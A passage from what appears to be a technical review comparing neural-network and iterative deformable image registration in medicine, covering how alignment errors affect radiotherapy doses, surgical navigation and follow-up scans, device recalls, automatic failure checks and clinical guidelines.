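Because the solver is separate from the network, users can change the type of deformation or the smoothness penalty without retraining. The solver also handles different voxel sizes, which may help explain why DIO did much better than VoxelMorph on the IBSR18 brain scans.

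Jena and colleagues' method guarantees a local minimum only for the feature-matching objective, and the features still come from a trained network. If an unfamiliar contrast produces misleading features, the solver will align them precisely, which may leave the anatomy misaligned.

### How refinement can make an alignment worse

Refinement lowers the objective, which improves the alignment only if the objective is lowest where the anatomy matches. Squared difference does not meet this condition in the earlier T1–T2 example, because white matter in one scan is closer in brightness to fluid in the other than to white matter. Even if a network has matched the white matter correctly, refinement with this measure can undo the match. The grey matter between the white matter and the fluid is also closer in brightness, so the squared difference falls with every step away from the correct position.

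SSIM would fail on this pair too. Take a small region that is half grey matter and half white matter, correctly aligned in both scans. The bright half of one scan lies on the dark half of the other, so SSIM is about −0.93, close to its worst value of −1. If the field moves the border between grey and white matter out of the region in one scan, leaving only white matter there, SSIM rises to about zero. Refinement would therefore tend to push the matching borders apart. Chen, He and colleagues leave pairs with different contrasts to future work.

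Refinement can fail even with a suitable similarity measure. If the network's prediction places a fold of cortex on the neighbouring fold, a small movement in either direction may make the match worse, so refinement leaves the error in place. Refinement also can't find a correct match for a region that has no counterpart in the other image, such as a surgical cavity, even if the objective improves.

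### When an iterative method is safer

An iterative method is usually safer when an image pair differs from the training data in an untested way, such as showing a laboratory specimen or an organ the network never trained on. The user can choose a similarity measure that suits the pair and register scans with unusual voxels or a limited field of view without making them fit a network's input format. Iterative programs can now use graphics processors, so speed is seldom a reason to prefer the network in these cases.

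For T1-weighted brain scans prepared in the same way as the training scans, a good network is probably the better choice. In LUMIR, the best networks led on such scans even when the scans came from new hospitals. In *The LUMirage*, Jena and colleagues also find it plausible that newer networks beat iterative methods on unfamiliar T1-weighted scans, because these networks borrow components from iterative optimisation. A network with MIND inputs may also be the better choice for T1–T2 pairs, if the validation results hold up in independent tests.

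The advantage of an iterative method depends on having someone who can tune the program and recognise when to run it again.

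## What can a wrong registration do to a patient?

A wrong displacement field can harm a patient only if a clinical decision depends on the part that is wrong. That decision may be where to aim a radiotherapy beam, how much more radiation an organ can take, where to place an electrode in surgery, or, at follow-up, whether a treatment is working. Regulators have recalled several radiotherapy and surgical systems over faults in aligning or displaying images, though none of those recalls mentions a neural network.

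### From displacement field to radiation dose

Before a radiotherapy session, software usually aligns a scan taken that day with the planning scan, and staff move the treatment couch to correct the difference. This alignment is normally rigid. If it is wrong, the beam hits the wrong tissue.

The team uses deformable registration to copy outlines to a new scan or add up doses from several sessions. Most clinics don't add up doses this way and assume that the patient received the planned dose, according to *Pelvic dose accumulation accuracy in a CBCT based online adaptive radiotherapy system*. That assumption doesn't hold in online adaptive radiotherapy, because the team makes a new plan at each session to fit that day's anatomy. The software therefore uses displacement fields to transfer each session's dose to one common scan. As *Evaluation of hybrid DIR performance using controlling structures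 and points of interest* explains, clinicians can then use the running total to decide whether to change the plan for later sessions.

### A 3 mm error in steep and uniform dose

The effect of a registration error depends on how quickly the dose changes near the error. In this invented example, the whole tumour receives 100% of the prescribed dose, and outside it the dose falls by 5 percentage points per millimetre. A point in the bowel wall, 4 mm from the tumour, receives 80%. The displacement field is wrong by 3 mm, so the software reads the dose 3 mm away from that point.

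| Location and direction of the 3 mm error | True dose | Recorded dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel wall, away from the tumour | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| Bowel wall, towards the tumour | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Bowel wall, parallel to the tumour's edge | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Middle of the tumour, any direction | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the prescription was 50 Gy (gray, the unit of absorbed radiation), the error in the first row makes the software record 32.5 Gy for bowel wall that received 40 Gy. Suppose the tumour returns, and the team wants to keep the total dose to this part of the bowel below 45 Gy. A second course that adds 12 Gy there appears to bring the total to 44.5 Gy, but the true total is 52 Gy. Real limits also depend on the dose per session and the time between courses. *Robust organ mapped dose*, which deals with this kind of repeat treatment, warns that subtle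 deformation failures can be hard to detect.

An error in a copied outline can change the dose the patient receives. If the software draws the edge of the bowel 3 mm too far from the tumour, the new plan will protect the bowel only beyond that line. The true edge, which is closer to the tumour, may get a dose 15 points higher than the team intended.

When doses from several sessions are summed, their errors may partly cancel. If each of 25 sessions has an error of about 15 points in a random direction, the error in the average will typically be about 15 ÷ √25 = 3 points. But if the software makes the same error every time, the average is still wrong by 15 points. This could happen if a network consistently misaligns one scanner's images in the same way.

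Dose gradients vary widely in practice. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* (Li, Furutani and Beltran, 2026) compares ordinary photon beams with proton beams, which stop at a chosen depth. Beyond the depth of maximum dose, a 1 cm change in depth alters a photon dose by about 3%, though the dose falls much faster at the beam's sides. Near the far end of a proton beam, the same change can cause an error of up to 90%. In proton treatment of the eye, the dose can fall from 90% to 10% within about 1 mm, so a 3 mm error there could make tissue that gets almost no dose appear to get nearly the full dose, or the reverse.

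### Measured effects on dose and outlines

An error of 3 mm is realistic for conventional software. In *Evaluation of Deformable Image Registration Methods for Dose Monitoring*, Rigaud, Simon and colleagues (2015) tested ten approaches on weekly CT scans of 15 patients with head and neck cancer. Two observers marked 14 landmarks on each scan, and the best approaches had an average error of 2.44 mm. *A four-dimensional dynamic conformal arc approach for real-time tumor tracking* cites a study at several institutions that found an average error of 3.29 mm for commercial programs. It also cites a test of outlines copied between chest scans from different phases of breathing, in which 91.8% were acceptable or needed only minor revision and the rest, about one in twelve, needed more work.

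To measure the effect on dose, researchers need to know the true deformation. In *Geometric evaluation and quantifying dosimetric impact of diverse deformable image registration algorithms*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deformed planning CT scans from five patients with pancreatic cancer by simulating breathing movements of up to 38 mm and shifting the stomach, duodenum and small bowel by 5 mm in each of two directions. Two commercial programs, Eclipse and MIM, then registered the original scans to the deformed ones using conventional algorithms that match brightness. The table shows the errors in the displacement fields, averaged over the five patients. These figures come from the detailed results because the abstract assigns some of them to the wrong organs.

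| Region | Eclipse, mean | MIM, mean | Eclipse, 90th percentile | MIM, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 2.8 mm | 1.1 mm | 4.4 mm | 2.1 mm |
| Stomach and duodenum | 5.2 mm | 2.5 mm | 10.8 mm | 5.8 mm |
| Small bowel | 4.8 mm | 2.7 mm | 9.6 mm | 5.9 mm |

One patient accounts for much of the difference between the programs. In that patient's stomach and duodenum, the average error was 12.4 mm with Eclipse and 2.2 mm with MIM. Without this patient, the averages for that region would be 3.4 mm and 2.5 mm. A hospital that knew only Eclipse's usual accuracy would have had no warning of such a large error.

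Liu and colleagues then recalculated each treatment plan on the true deformed scan and on the scans produced by the two programs. In the stomach, duodenum and small bowel, the dose error averaged 2.3% of the prescription with Eclipse and 1.0% with MIM, or about 1.7 Gy and 0.75 Gy for a prescription of 75 Gy. The maximum dose to these organs was within 2% of the true value with Eclipse and 1% with MIM.

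The averages may understate these dose errors, which look small beside the errors in millimetres. The researchers kept the sign of each error, so a point 15% too high and another 15% too low would average to zero. The spread is more informative, and it grew with the registration error, with correlations above 0.8.

The simulation was also easier than clinical work, because each deformed scan was a copy of the original. An earlier study of the same five patients used real cone-beam CT scans and found average errors of 4.2 to 5.2 mm on the surface of the stomach and duodenum, compared with 1.2 to 3.1 mm for the whole of these organs in the simulation. Liu and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent, although the earlier errors were 2.4 mm larger on average. It is unclear from their paper whether the earlier study used MIM or a deep-learning method.

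A poor registration sometimes makes little difference to treatment. *Added value of non-rigid image registration for intrafraction dose accumulation* compared rigid and deformable registration for movement during prostate radiotherapy sessions. Rigid registration couldn't follow the bladder and rectum as they changed shape, especially when gas passed through the rectum, but this limitation had no significant effect on whether the treatment met the clinical dose limits.

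Researchers have begun to use networks for the same task. *Cumulative dose assessment with transformer-based deformable image registration addition* describes a network for adding external radiotherapy and brachytherapy doses in cervical cancer. The network aligned organs more accurately than VoxelMorph and Velocity, a commercial program. But as with the brain metastases described earlier, better overlap doesn't show that the summed dose is right. An error would matter most in the bowel wall next to the applicator, where the dose falls steeply.

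*Adaptive Radiotherapy in the Era of Image Guidance and Artificial Intelligence* advises against treating a summed dose as an exact measurement. It also recommends stronger evidence when clinicians will use the sum to make an immediate decision than when they will use it to review past treatment. This seems sensible, because a wrong sum can harm a patient only if someone acts on it.

### Surgical navigation

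A surgical navigation system tracks an instrument and displays its position on a scan of the patient, so the scan must be registered to the patient's actual position. If the alignment is shifted by 3 mm, the instrument appears 3 mm from its true position. The displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance from the axis of rotation. At 80 mm from the axis, an error of 2 degrees displaces a point by 2.8 mm, which could be hard to see on the screen. The 25-degree errors mentioned earlier, when NiftyReg aligned MRI with ultrasound, would displace a point 50 mm from the axis by about 22 mm.

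Small errors matter in deep brain stimulation, in which a surgeon places electrodes in small structures deep inside the brain. *Class 1 Device Recall StealthStation DBS Software Nexframe AutoRegistration* (2020), a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), concerns an automatic registration feature sold by Medtronic. If the patient moved slightly during the registration scan, the surgeon and the software might both fail to detect the movement at first, and the surgeon could put the electrode in the wrong place. The FDA listed delayed or abandoned surgery and a second operation among the possible consequences. The recall began in 2019, and 61 customers had bought the affected combination of equipment. According to BioSpace's *FDA slaps Brainlab AG's Cranial IGS system with a Class I recall*, Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products with a reasonable probability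 of causing serious harm or death.

The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Brainlab Cranial Navigation System* (2016) describes the recall of a navigation system for brain surgery, which began in April 2013. According to ICIJ's *Recall of Brainlab Cranial Navigation System*, which reproduces FDA data, small inaccuracies from separate steps could add up until the system displayed instruments in the wrong place. Even if a registration is accurate enough on its own, the total error may be too large once tracking and setup errors are added.

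A display can also be wrong even when the registration is correct, because of a fault that a better registration method wouldn't fix. In another Class I recall of StealthStation software, the FDA described a biopsy depth gauge that could fall out of sync with the rest of the screen and show the needle in the wrong position.

Pallua describes a network that refines a rough alignment for ear, nose and throat surgery before a conventional program completes it. The network improved accuracy, but only in tests on phantoms (artificial models of the body), which don't reproduce the movement and varied anatomy of real patients.

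### Follow-up scans

A registration error can make a stable lesion appear to grow or shrink. Suppose a round lesion is 10 mm across in two scans taken six months apart. If the software copies the old outline to the new scan and wrongly moves the whole edge outwards by 1 mm, the outline becomes 12 mm across and its volume increases by 73%. If it moves the edge inwards by 1 mm, the volume falls by 49%. Shifting the whole outline 1 mm in one direction would leave the volume unchanged.

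That shift still matters if the software subtracts one scan from the other. For a bright lesion on a dark background, the resulting image has a bright crescent on one side and a dark one on the other. A reader who notices only the bright crescent could mistake it for new growth.

Measurements of brain shrinkage can be even more sensitive, because some programs calculate volume changes directly from the displacement field. If the field wrongly compresses a structure by 1% along each axis, the calculated volume is 0.99³, or about 0.97, of the original, so the program reports a 3% loss that didn't happen. In a structure 40 mm long, that compression is only 0.4 mm from end to end, less than half the width of a 1 mm voxel.

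A wrong registration could show a change that didn't happen and lead a clinician to stop a treatment that works, or it could hide a lesion's growth and let the lesion go untreated. The risk is lower if a radiologist measures the lesion separately on each original scan, because those measurements don't depend on the displacement field.

Xie and colleagues developed their abdominal network partly to track tumour shrinkage during radiotherapy. Their landmark errors averaged 1.91 mm, with a standard deviation of 1.18 mm, which is large compared with a 1 mm change at the edge of a small tumour. Some of their registered images also contained streak artefacts that the software had warped along with the anatomy.

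### Recalls and incidents in radiotherapy

The recall closest to the dose-summing example involved MRIdian, ViewRay's combined MRI and radiotherapy machine. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MRIdian Linac Systems* (2020) describes a fault that could misalign a patient's earlier dose with the current scan. The software would then base the next plan on the wrong dose history, so the patient could receive too much or too little radiation. The misalignment affected the predicted dose graph, but the user might not notice it. The recall began in November 2019 and covered 32 systems. In its notice to customers, ViewRay (2019) reported no cases of the fault affecting a patient.

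The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Brainlab AG ExacTrac 6.0.x* (2015) covered 361 systems that could display the wrong reference image when staff positioned a patient. The fault was in the display, but Brainlab also reminded users that automatic alignment can go wrong among similar structures such as vertebrae. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Education*, from a US incident-reporting system, lists one such case, in which automatic registration aligned the wrong vertebra for stereotactic radiotherapy. This treatment is given in a few large doses, so one misplaced session can be a substantial part of it. Clarity PSO's *Aggregate Report* (2018), from the same system, includes a case in which a software setting swapped left and right when two images were combined.

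Pennsylvania DEP's *MRE Events March 2025 August 2025* describes a 2025 incident in which a patient was having 15 sessions of radiotherapy to the pancreas. At the last session, the expected shifts were within tolerance, but a later review found that the alignment was wrong by 2.4 cm lengthwise and 1 cm vertically. About 95% of the target volumes received less than half the prescribed dose. If the sessions were equal and only this one was affected, those parts of the target lost at least 3.3% of the dose for the full course. With the same error in every session, they would have lost more than half. The published description doesn't establish whether software or a person made the match.

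### What the absence of reported injuries means

None of these recalls and incidents documents an injury caused by a learned registration network. The Brainlab recalls began in 2013 and 2015, before networks such as VoxelMorph existed. The FDA attributed the 2019 MRIdian and Medtronic faults to software design but didn't specify whether the registration method was learned or iterative. The reports from Pennsylvania and RO-ILS don't establish which type was used either. These cases show that registration errors can reach clinical care, but not whether networks cause more of them than iterative methods do.

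The lack of a documented injury is weak evidence that networks are safe. These records are a small selection, and the FDA's MAUDE database of individual reports on device problems may contain cases that never led to a recall. Staff also have to recognise an error before they can report it. If a patient develops bowel damage months after radiotherapy, the clinical team may regard it as a known side effect and never re-examine the registration.

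Suppose a network's errors injure ten patients, staff trace two of the injuries to registration, and they have a 50% chance of reporting each of those two. On average, this produces one report, but there is a 25% chance of none. Even a report that reaches a public database may not identify the software as a neural network. The number of reports also depends on how often hospitals use these networks, so a dangerous product with few users could go years without a reported injury.

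All National Health Service radiotherapy providers subscribe to the UK's error-reporting system, though reporting is voluntary, according to UKHSA's *Safer radiotherapy biennial RTE analysis and learning report 8*. UKHSA's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 49* counted 4,277 reports of all kinds of radiotherapy error between December 2025 and March 2026, and 97.3% of them described events with little or no effect on the patient. These reports also cover only errors that someone noticed, so the percentage doesn't measure how often an undetected misalignment changes a patient's dose.

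## Can software detect a failed registration?

Software can detect some failed registrations, especially gross ones, and an automatic warning could reveal errors that staff miss. But an alignment can be wrong without showing any of the common warning signs, and researchers have rarely tested the warning systems on unfamiliar scans.

### Image similarity

The simplest check quickly measures how similar the warped moving image is to the fixed image at every voxel. *Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration*, a radiotherapy guidance paper, suggests using low similarity to find areas that need a closer look.

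High similarity is much weaker evidence that a registration is correct, because different displacement fields can produce the same warped image. *Solving the where problem and quantifying geometric variation in neuroanatomy* points out that an image looks the same after a deformation that moves tissue only along lines of equal brightness, just as walking along a contour line doesn't change your height.

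Rohlfing (2011), in *Image Similarity and Tissue Overlaps as Surrogates for Image Registration Accuracy*, wrote a "registration" program that deliberately produced highly inaccurate displacement fields, yet it scored extremely well on image similarity and on the overlap of whole tissue types such as grey matter. A program could do this by ranking all the voxels in each scan by brightness and matching the brightest fixed voxel to the brightest moving voxel, the second brightest to the second brightest, and so on. The warped image would look almost exactly like the fixed one. Grey matter would mostly land on grey matter too, because brightness largely determines the tissue type, but a voxel at the back of the brain may be matched to one at the front. Of the measures Rohlfing tested, only the overlap of small, localised structures was a reliable way to detect the bad fields.

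Rohlfing and Avants (2012), in *“Nonparametric Local Smoothing” is not image registration*, tested a published algorithm that its developers had judged by image similarity alone. Using the developers' data, they found that the algorithm made the images look alike without computing accurate transformations.

Similarity is an especially weak check when the registration program has already optimised it. All the LUMIR teams used a form of cross-correlation as their similarity term, so a high cross-correlation afterwards would mainly show that the optimisation had worked. A different measure would be more independent, but according to the radiotherapy guidance, acceptable values are hard to set because they depend on the images and their modalities.

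Large errors aren't necessarily easier to detect than small ones. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-Guided Interventions* (Unberath, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that align a three-dimensional scan with X-rays taken during a procedure. It explains that common similarity measures reflect the true misalignment well when it is small but poorly when it is large. For example, a spine shifted by half a vertebra may match the X-ray worse than one shifted by a whole vertebra.

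### Overlap of structures

A hospital could use the Dice score as an automatic check by having a segmentation network outline the same organs in both scans. The registration would then warp one set of outlines, and the score would measure how well it overlaps the other. The segmentation network might also fail on unfamiliar scans. Even with perfect outlines, the check would miss errors inside them, because Dice measures only how well the outlined regions overlap. Suppose the software wrongly rotates the inside of a round organ by 20 degrees about its centre. The outline stays the same and the Dice score is 1, but a small tumour 30 mm from the centre is about 10 mm out of place.

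In LUMIR, the usual measures track landmark error only loosely. The table lists averages from Chen and colleagues, ordered by landmark error on the familiar test set. The round-trip error, explained below, comes from other scans.

| Method | Landmark error | Dice | Folded volume | Round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadeForLife | 3.07 mm | 0.778 | 0.012% | 0.57 mm |
| honkamj | 3.09 mm | 0.785 | 0.003% | 0.05 mm |
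| deedsBCV | 3.10 mm | 0.696 | 0.0002% | 0.16 mm |
| VFA | 3.14 mm | 0.777 | 0.070% | 0.68 mm |
| FireANTs Greedy | 3.15 mm | 0.752 | 0 | 0.79 mm |
| SynthMorph | 3.23 mm | 0.722 | 0.00001% | 0.05 mm |
| ANTs SyN | 3.48 mm | 0.703 | 0 | 0.19 mm |
| VoxelMorph | 3.53 mm | 0.714 | 1.22% | 0.60 mm |
| No deformation | 4.38 mm | 0.555 | 0 | 0 |

The iterative method deedsBCV had the lowest Dice score of all 21 methods but the third-smallest landmark error. The best landmark errors are so close together that its exact rank means little, but anyone who judged it by Dice alone would have rejected a method that aligned the landmarks about as well as the winner.

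The evidence is worse on whether Dice can identify the bad registrations from a single method, which is what a clinic needs to know. In LUMIR, even the strongest correlations between Dice and landmark error were weak, at −0.347 for ANTs and −0.377 with no deformation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so Dice accounted for 12% of the variation in landmark error with ANTs and about 0.5% with honkamj. For honkamj, a Dice score 0.05 higher went with a landmark error only 0.11 mm lower, while the standard deviation of the error was nearly 1 mm.

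Landmark error might be more closely related to Dice score if the landmarks were better placed, and Chen and colleagues propose placing them on the important borders of particular structures in future competitions. For now, a high average Dice score is weak evidence that a particular point is in the right place.

### Folding

Folding is direct evidence of a fault, and it can reveal failures that other measures miss. *Learning Where to Trust* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on pairs of abdominal MRI and CT scans. The network TransMorph scored better than SyN on Dice (0.880 vs. 0.821) and on a similarity measure based on MIND, but it folded 20.7% of the voxels, while SyN folded none.

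Folding can also increase when a network receives unfamiliar images. Honkamaa and Marttinen found much more folding in the version of their network that took the original brightness values as input. They traced the increase to T1–T2 pairs, for which the network predicted "very unrealistic deformations".

A registration without folds can still be inaccurate. In the table above, ANTs has no folded volume but the third-largest landmark error. A network that responds weakly to an unfamiliar contrast and predicts small, smooth displacements would easily pass a folding check.

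It is also unclear how much folding should trigger an alarm. Chen and colleagues found no universal threshold, though they cite suggested tolerances of 0.2% to 2% in radiotherapy. In a typical brain of about 1.9 litres, 0.2% is nearly 4 millilitres. Folding of that volume could be harmless if scattered through tissue that nobody will treat, but serious if beside a tumour. A map of the folds is therefore more useful to a clinician than the percentage.

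### Agreement between forward and backward fields

Software can also register the images in both directions, map each point to the other image and back, and measure how far it ends up from where it started. A registration is called inverse consistent if this round-trip error is zero. uniGradICON's training penalty uses the same error.

Suppose a structure has really moved 12 mm, but the forward field moves it 7 mm and the backward field moves it back 12 mm. The structure ends up 5 mm from where it started, so at least one field must be wrong, though the check can't show which. If the backward field instead moves it back 7 mm, the structure returns exactly to its starting point even though both fields are wrong by 5 mm. This is quite likely when one network produces both fields, because the same weakness can make it underestimate both movements.

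Some methods make the two fields agree by design, so checking their agreement reveals little about whether the registration failed. honkamj and SynthMorph both had round-trip errors of about 0.05 mm, and VFA had 0.68 mm, but VFA's average landmark error fell between theirs. ANTs had a round-trip error of 0.06 mm when a single run produced both fields and 0.19 mm when the organisers ran it separately in each direction. Separate runs are a better test because the two fields could have been inconsistent.

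Registering scans in a longer circuit, such as from A to B, then to C and back to A, gives errors more chances to show. *Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration* (Chahrour, Obeid and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier method of this kind whose results correlated with target registration error. But errors can still cancel along the way, and this circuit needs a third scan, which some patients don't have.

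### Uncertainty estimates

A network can also estimate how uncertain its prediction is. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* distinguishes two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the images, for example when noise or uniform tissue makes several matches equally plausible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model and its training data, so this type should rise on an unfamiliar contrast. None of the 41 methods in the review gives an uncertainty estimate for each case. The review calls this a missed opportunity but not a barrier to clinical use, because hospitals have long used conventional programs without such estimates.

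Monte Carlo dropout is one way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The software runs the network many times on the same pair of images, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and measures how much the arrows vary. A snapshot ensemble measures how much the arrows vary between copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Other networks have an extra output trained to predict the variance directly.

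The repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. If 20 runs all give an arrow between 6.8 and 7.2 mm long and the correct length is 12 mm, the spread suggests an uncertainty of a fraction of a millimetre, but the error is about 5 mm. This could happen if every version of the network learned the same faulty rule, such as treating the brighter side of a border as white matter. *Adaptive Conditional Contrast-Agnostic Deformable Image Registration with Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) states more generally that variation around a model's average prediction may not correlate with registration error. It also says that existing learned estimates work only for pairs of scans with the same contrast.

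*Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* (2026) tested whether a network's uncertainty was highest where its errors were largest. In each image, the researchers compared the 20% of pixels with the highest uncertainty to the 20% with the largest errors. Chance alone would give an overlap of 20%. The median overlap was 51.1% on heart MRI scans (the ACDC dataset) and 60.7% on heart ultrasound images (the CAMUS dataset). Counting pixels up to three pixels apart as overlapping raised these figures to 79.7% and 88.5%, but it also raises the overlap expected by chance.

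The uncertainty map clearly contains some information, but this test can't show that it detects failed registrations. The test measured error as the remaining difference in brightness between the fixed and warped images, so the map was partly predicting image similarity, which has the weaknesses described above. The test also ranked pixels within a single image. Every image has a most uncertain 20%, however good or bad the registration is, so a clinic would still need a threshold for rejecting the whole result.

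Guo and colleagues' network, ReliMorph, measures ambiguity more directly. At each voxel, it compares the fixed image's features with those at nearby positions in the moving image and gives each candidate match a probability. It then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, scaled so that 0 means one candidate has all the probability and 1 means all are equally likely. For example, three candidates with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.36. Where the match looks unreliable, the network can shorten its update to as little as a quarter of the original size.

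This is a sensible way to handle ambiguous tissue, but even a clear best match among the nearby candidates can be wrong if the true match lies outside the search area. ReliMorph also outputs a final confidence map. It learns to produce this map from local image similarity and lowers the confidence where the forward and backward fields disagree. Uniform tissue can match well even where the arrows are wrong, so training would encourage high confidence there. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that smooth fields and inverse consistency do not show that the anatomy is correct.

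### Detecting unfamiliar scans

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a scan resembles the training data, not whether the alignment is correct. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a detector that uses a normalizing flow, a model that learns how probable different feature values are. If a new scan's features are very improbable, the software can warn the user before running the main network.

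The researchers built the detector for a classification network, using 294 T1-weighted MRI scans of people with brain tumours. Their test set includes simulated head movement, uneven shading, added noise, low resolution and registration errors, with 75 scans of each. It also includes 80 scans from another imaging centre that the detector should accept, because a detector that rejected every scan from a new hospital would be useless in practice.

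Such a detector could catch a skipped preprocessing step, but it can't replace checking the result. Some warnings would be unnecessary, because a registration network can succeed on an unfamiliar scan, as VFA did on macaques in one of the two studies. A detector that examines scans one at a time would also miss failures on pairs whose scans each look ordinary, for example when the required movement is much larger than any in training.

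The detector or uncertainty estimate needs its own test on new data. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) offers a good design for this, although it studies image generation. The researchers train their model on CT scans from Oxford and use a separate dataset to test whether uncertainty still tracks errors after a distribution shift. The training scans had no stents, small tubes that hold blood vessels open, so they also test whether uncertainty can identify slices that contain them. A registration study could do the same with scans from a second hospital and measure errors by landmark distances.

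### A network that judges CT/MR registrations

A more direct approach is to train a second network on registrations whose quality is known. Chahrour and colleagues cite an earlier network that estimated deformable registration errors in simulated head and neck scans, with about 95% accuracy to within one voxel. Another, for lung CT, had an AUC of 0.882. Chahrour and colleagues themselves studied rigid registration of brain CT and MRI before stereotactic radiotherapy, where errors of a few millimetres can matter.

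The researchers used scans from 202 patients treated at the American University of Beirut Medical Center, with 128 patients for training, 33 for validation and 41 for testing. A commercial program, Velocity, had aligned each pair of scans, staff had adjusted the result where necessary and a radiation oncologist had approved it. These registrations were the good examples. To make one bad example per patient, they randomly shifted the MRI by up to 5 mm along each axis and rotated it by up to 5 degrees around each axis.

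The researchers resampled every MRI scan exactly once, in both the good and bad examples. Resampling blurs an image slightly, so if they had resampled only the bad examples an extra time, the network could have learned to detect blur instead of registration errors.

For each registration, the software selects 25 places on the skull and cuts out matching blocks of CT and MRI, each about 34 by 34 by 42 mm. The network estimates the probability that each pair of blocks is well aligned, and the average of the 25 probabilities is the registration's score. The software flags any registration that scores below 0.5871, a threshold the researchers chose using the validation patients and didn't change afterwards.

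| Test | Good registrations accepted | Bad registrations flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 test patients, artificial errors | 39 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 97.56% |
| 7 later patients, real errors | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 92.86% |

The network was right on only 85.9% of single blocks, and it accepted 150 of the 1,025 misaligned ones. Averaging over 25 blocks made it much more reliable, because a few mistakes seldom change the average enough to cross the threshold.

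After the researchers had finished the network and set the threshold, a physician rejected the initial registrations of seven more patients during routine review. The network flagged all seven of these registrations. It accepted six of the seven corrected versions and narrowly flagged the other, which scored 0.570.

These results are very good for a first test, but the network could still miss many errors. One bad registration in the main test scored 0.584, 0.003 below the threshold. Even a checker that misses a third of real errors would have about a 6% chance of catching all seven. The real errors also seem to have been harder to detect than the artificial ones, averaging 0.329 compared with 0.172. And because a physician had already caught all seven real errors, they can't show whether the network would catch errors that physicians miss.

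The artificial errors were mostly large for this kind of treatment. If the researchers drew each shift evenly from the allowed range, the typical total shift was about 5 mm, and only about one in 30 was under 2 mm. They don't report results by error size, so it is unclear how well the network detects an error of 1 or 2 mm.

The study didn't test the checker under a clear distribution shift either. Outside institutions supplied 49 of the 202 MRI scans, which added some variety, but these were the same type of scan as the rest, and Chahrour and colleagues don't report results for them separately. All the CT scans came from one scanner. The researchers also excluded patients with major changes after surgery, severe swelling or severe metal artefacts, though these patients may need a check most.

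A fixed threshold could be unreliable at another hospital. If its scanner raised every score by 0.3, five of the seven registrations that the physician rejected would pass, while a decrease of 0.3 would cause the checker to flag all seven corrected registrations. Chahrour and colleagues caution against assuming that the threshold will work for other registration tasks, and they present the score as a screening aid, with clinicians making the final decision.

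The method also doesn't extend directly to deformable registration. All 25 blocks are centred on the skull, which suits rigid alignment of the head. In deformable registration, the skull could match perfectly while a ventricle or tumour was several millimetres out of place.

### How many failures a checker would miss

Suppose a checker flags 90% of failed registrations (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of good ones (its specificity). A hospital runs 1,000 registrations, and 50 fail. The checker catches 45 failures and misses 5. It also raises 95 false alarms among the 950 good registrations, so only about a third of its 140 warnings are correct.

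Then the hospital replaces its scanner, and 300 of the next 1,000 registrations fail. The second row of the table shows the results if the checker works as well as before. The third shows the results if the new scans also reduce the checker's sensitivity to 60%.

| Situation | Failures | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Failures among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scans | 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
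| New scanner, checker unaffected | 300 | 270 | 30 | 70 | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |
| New scanner, sensitivity 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 | 70 | 120 of 750 (16%) |

Six times as many failures get through the same checker, and a registration that passes is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong. A hospital therefore can't use a published accuracy figure to judge how far to trust a pass unless it also knows how often its registrations fail. Chahrour and colleagues didn't estimate that rate, and half of their test cases were deliberately bad.

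The third row is more worrying, because the registration network and the checker may have been trained on similar scans and fail on the same patients. A hospital could watch for this by counting warnings. In the example, the number per 1,000 registrations rises from 140 to 340 if the checker is unaffected, and to 250 if its sensitivity falls to 60%. Either rise should prompt an investigation. But if the checker caught only 70 of the 300 failures, the number of warnings would stay at 140 and 230 failed registrations would go unflagged.

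## How should clinicians check a registration, and how well do they do it?

The argument for having trained staff check registrations has five steps:

1. Networks fail on some unfamiliar images.
2. They often give no warning when they fail.
3. Automatic checks miss some of these failures.
4. A trained person would catch some of the failures that remain.
5. The review costs less than the harm it prevents.

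The evidence so far shows that networks sometimes fail without warning and that automatic checks miss some failures, although researchers disagree about how often. It is less clear whether people can catch the remaining failures with a reasonable amount of effort. In tests, observers usually noticed misalignments of 2 mm or more where both scans showed clear borders, but even careful inspection of the warped image won't reveal an error inside tissue that looks uniform.

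### What the guidelines recommend

The best-known guidance is *Use of image registration and fusion algorithms and techniques in radiotherapy* (2017), from Task Group 132 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). It covers rigid and deformable registration, and warns that vendors document their software poorly, which leads clinics to use it as a "black box". It appeared a year before VoxelMorph, so its advice was written for conventional programs.

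Two papers have since extended the task group's recommendations. Lowther, Louwe and colleagues (2022) wrote *MIRSIG position paper* for radiotherapy departments in Australia and New Zealand. *Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration* gives the consensus of a European workshop. Both endorse the recommendations and add advice on using displacement fields to sum radiation doses, which the task group had left out.

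| Measure | Task Group 132, adapted by Lowther and colleagues | *Tools and recommendations* |
|---|---|---|
| Target registration error | Largest voxel dimension, about 2–3 mm | 2–3 mm |
| Mean distance between outlines | About 2–3 mm, or the uncertainty of the outlines | 2–3 mm |
| Dice score | About 0.80–0.90 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Jacobian determinant | Never negative; above or below 1 only where tissue should grow or shrink | 0 to 2, and close to 1 in most tissue |
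| Round-trip error | About 2–3 mm | Twice the voxel size |

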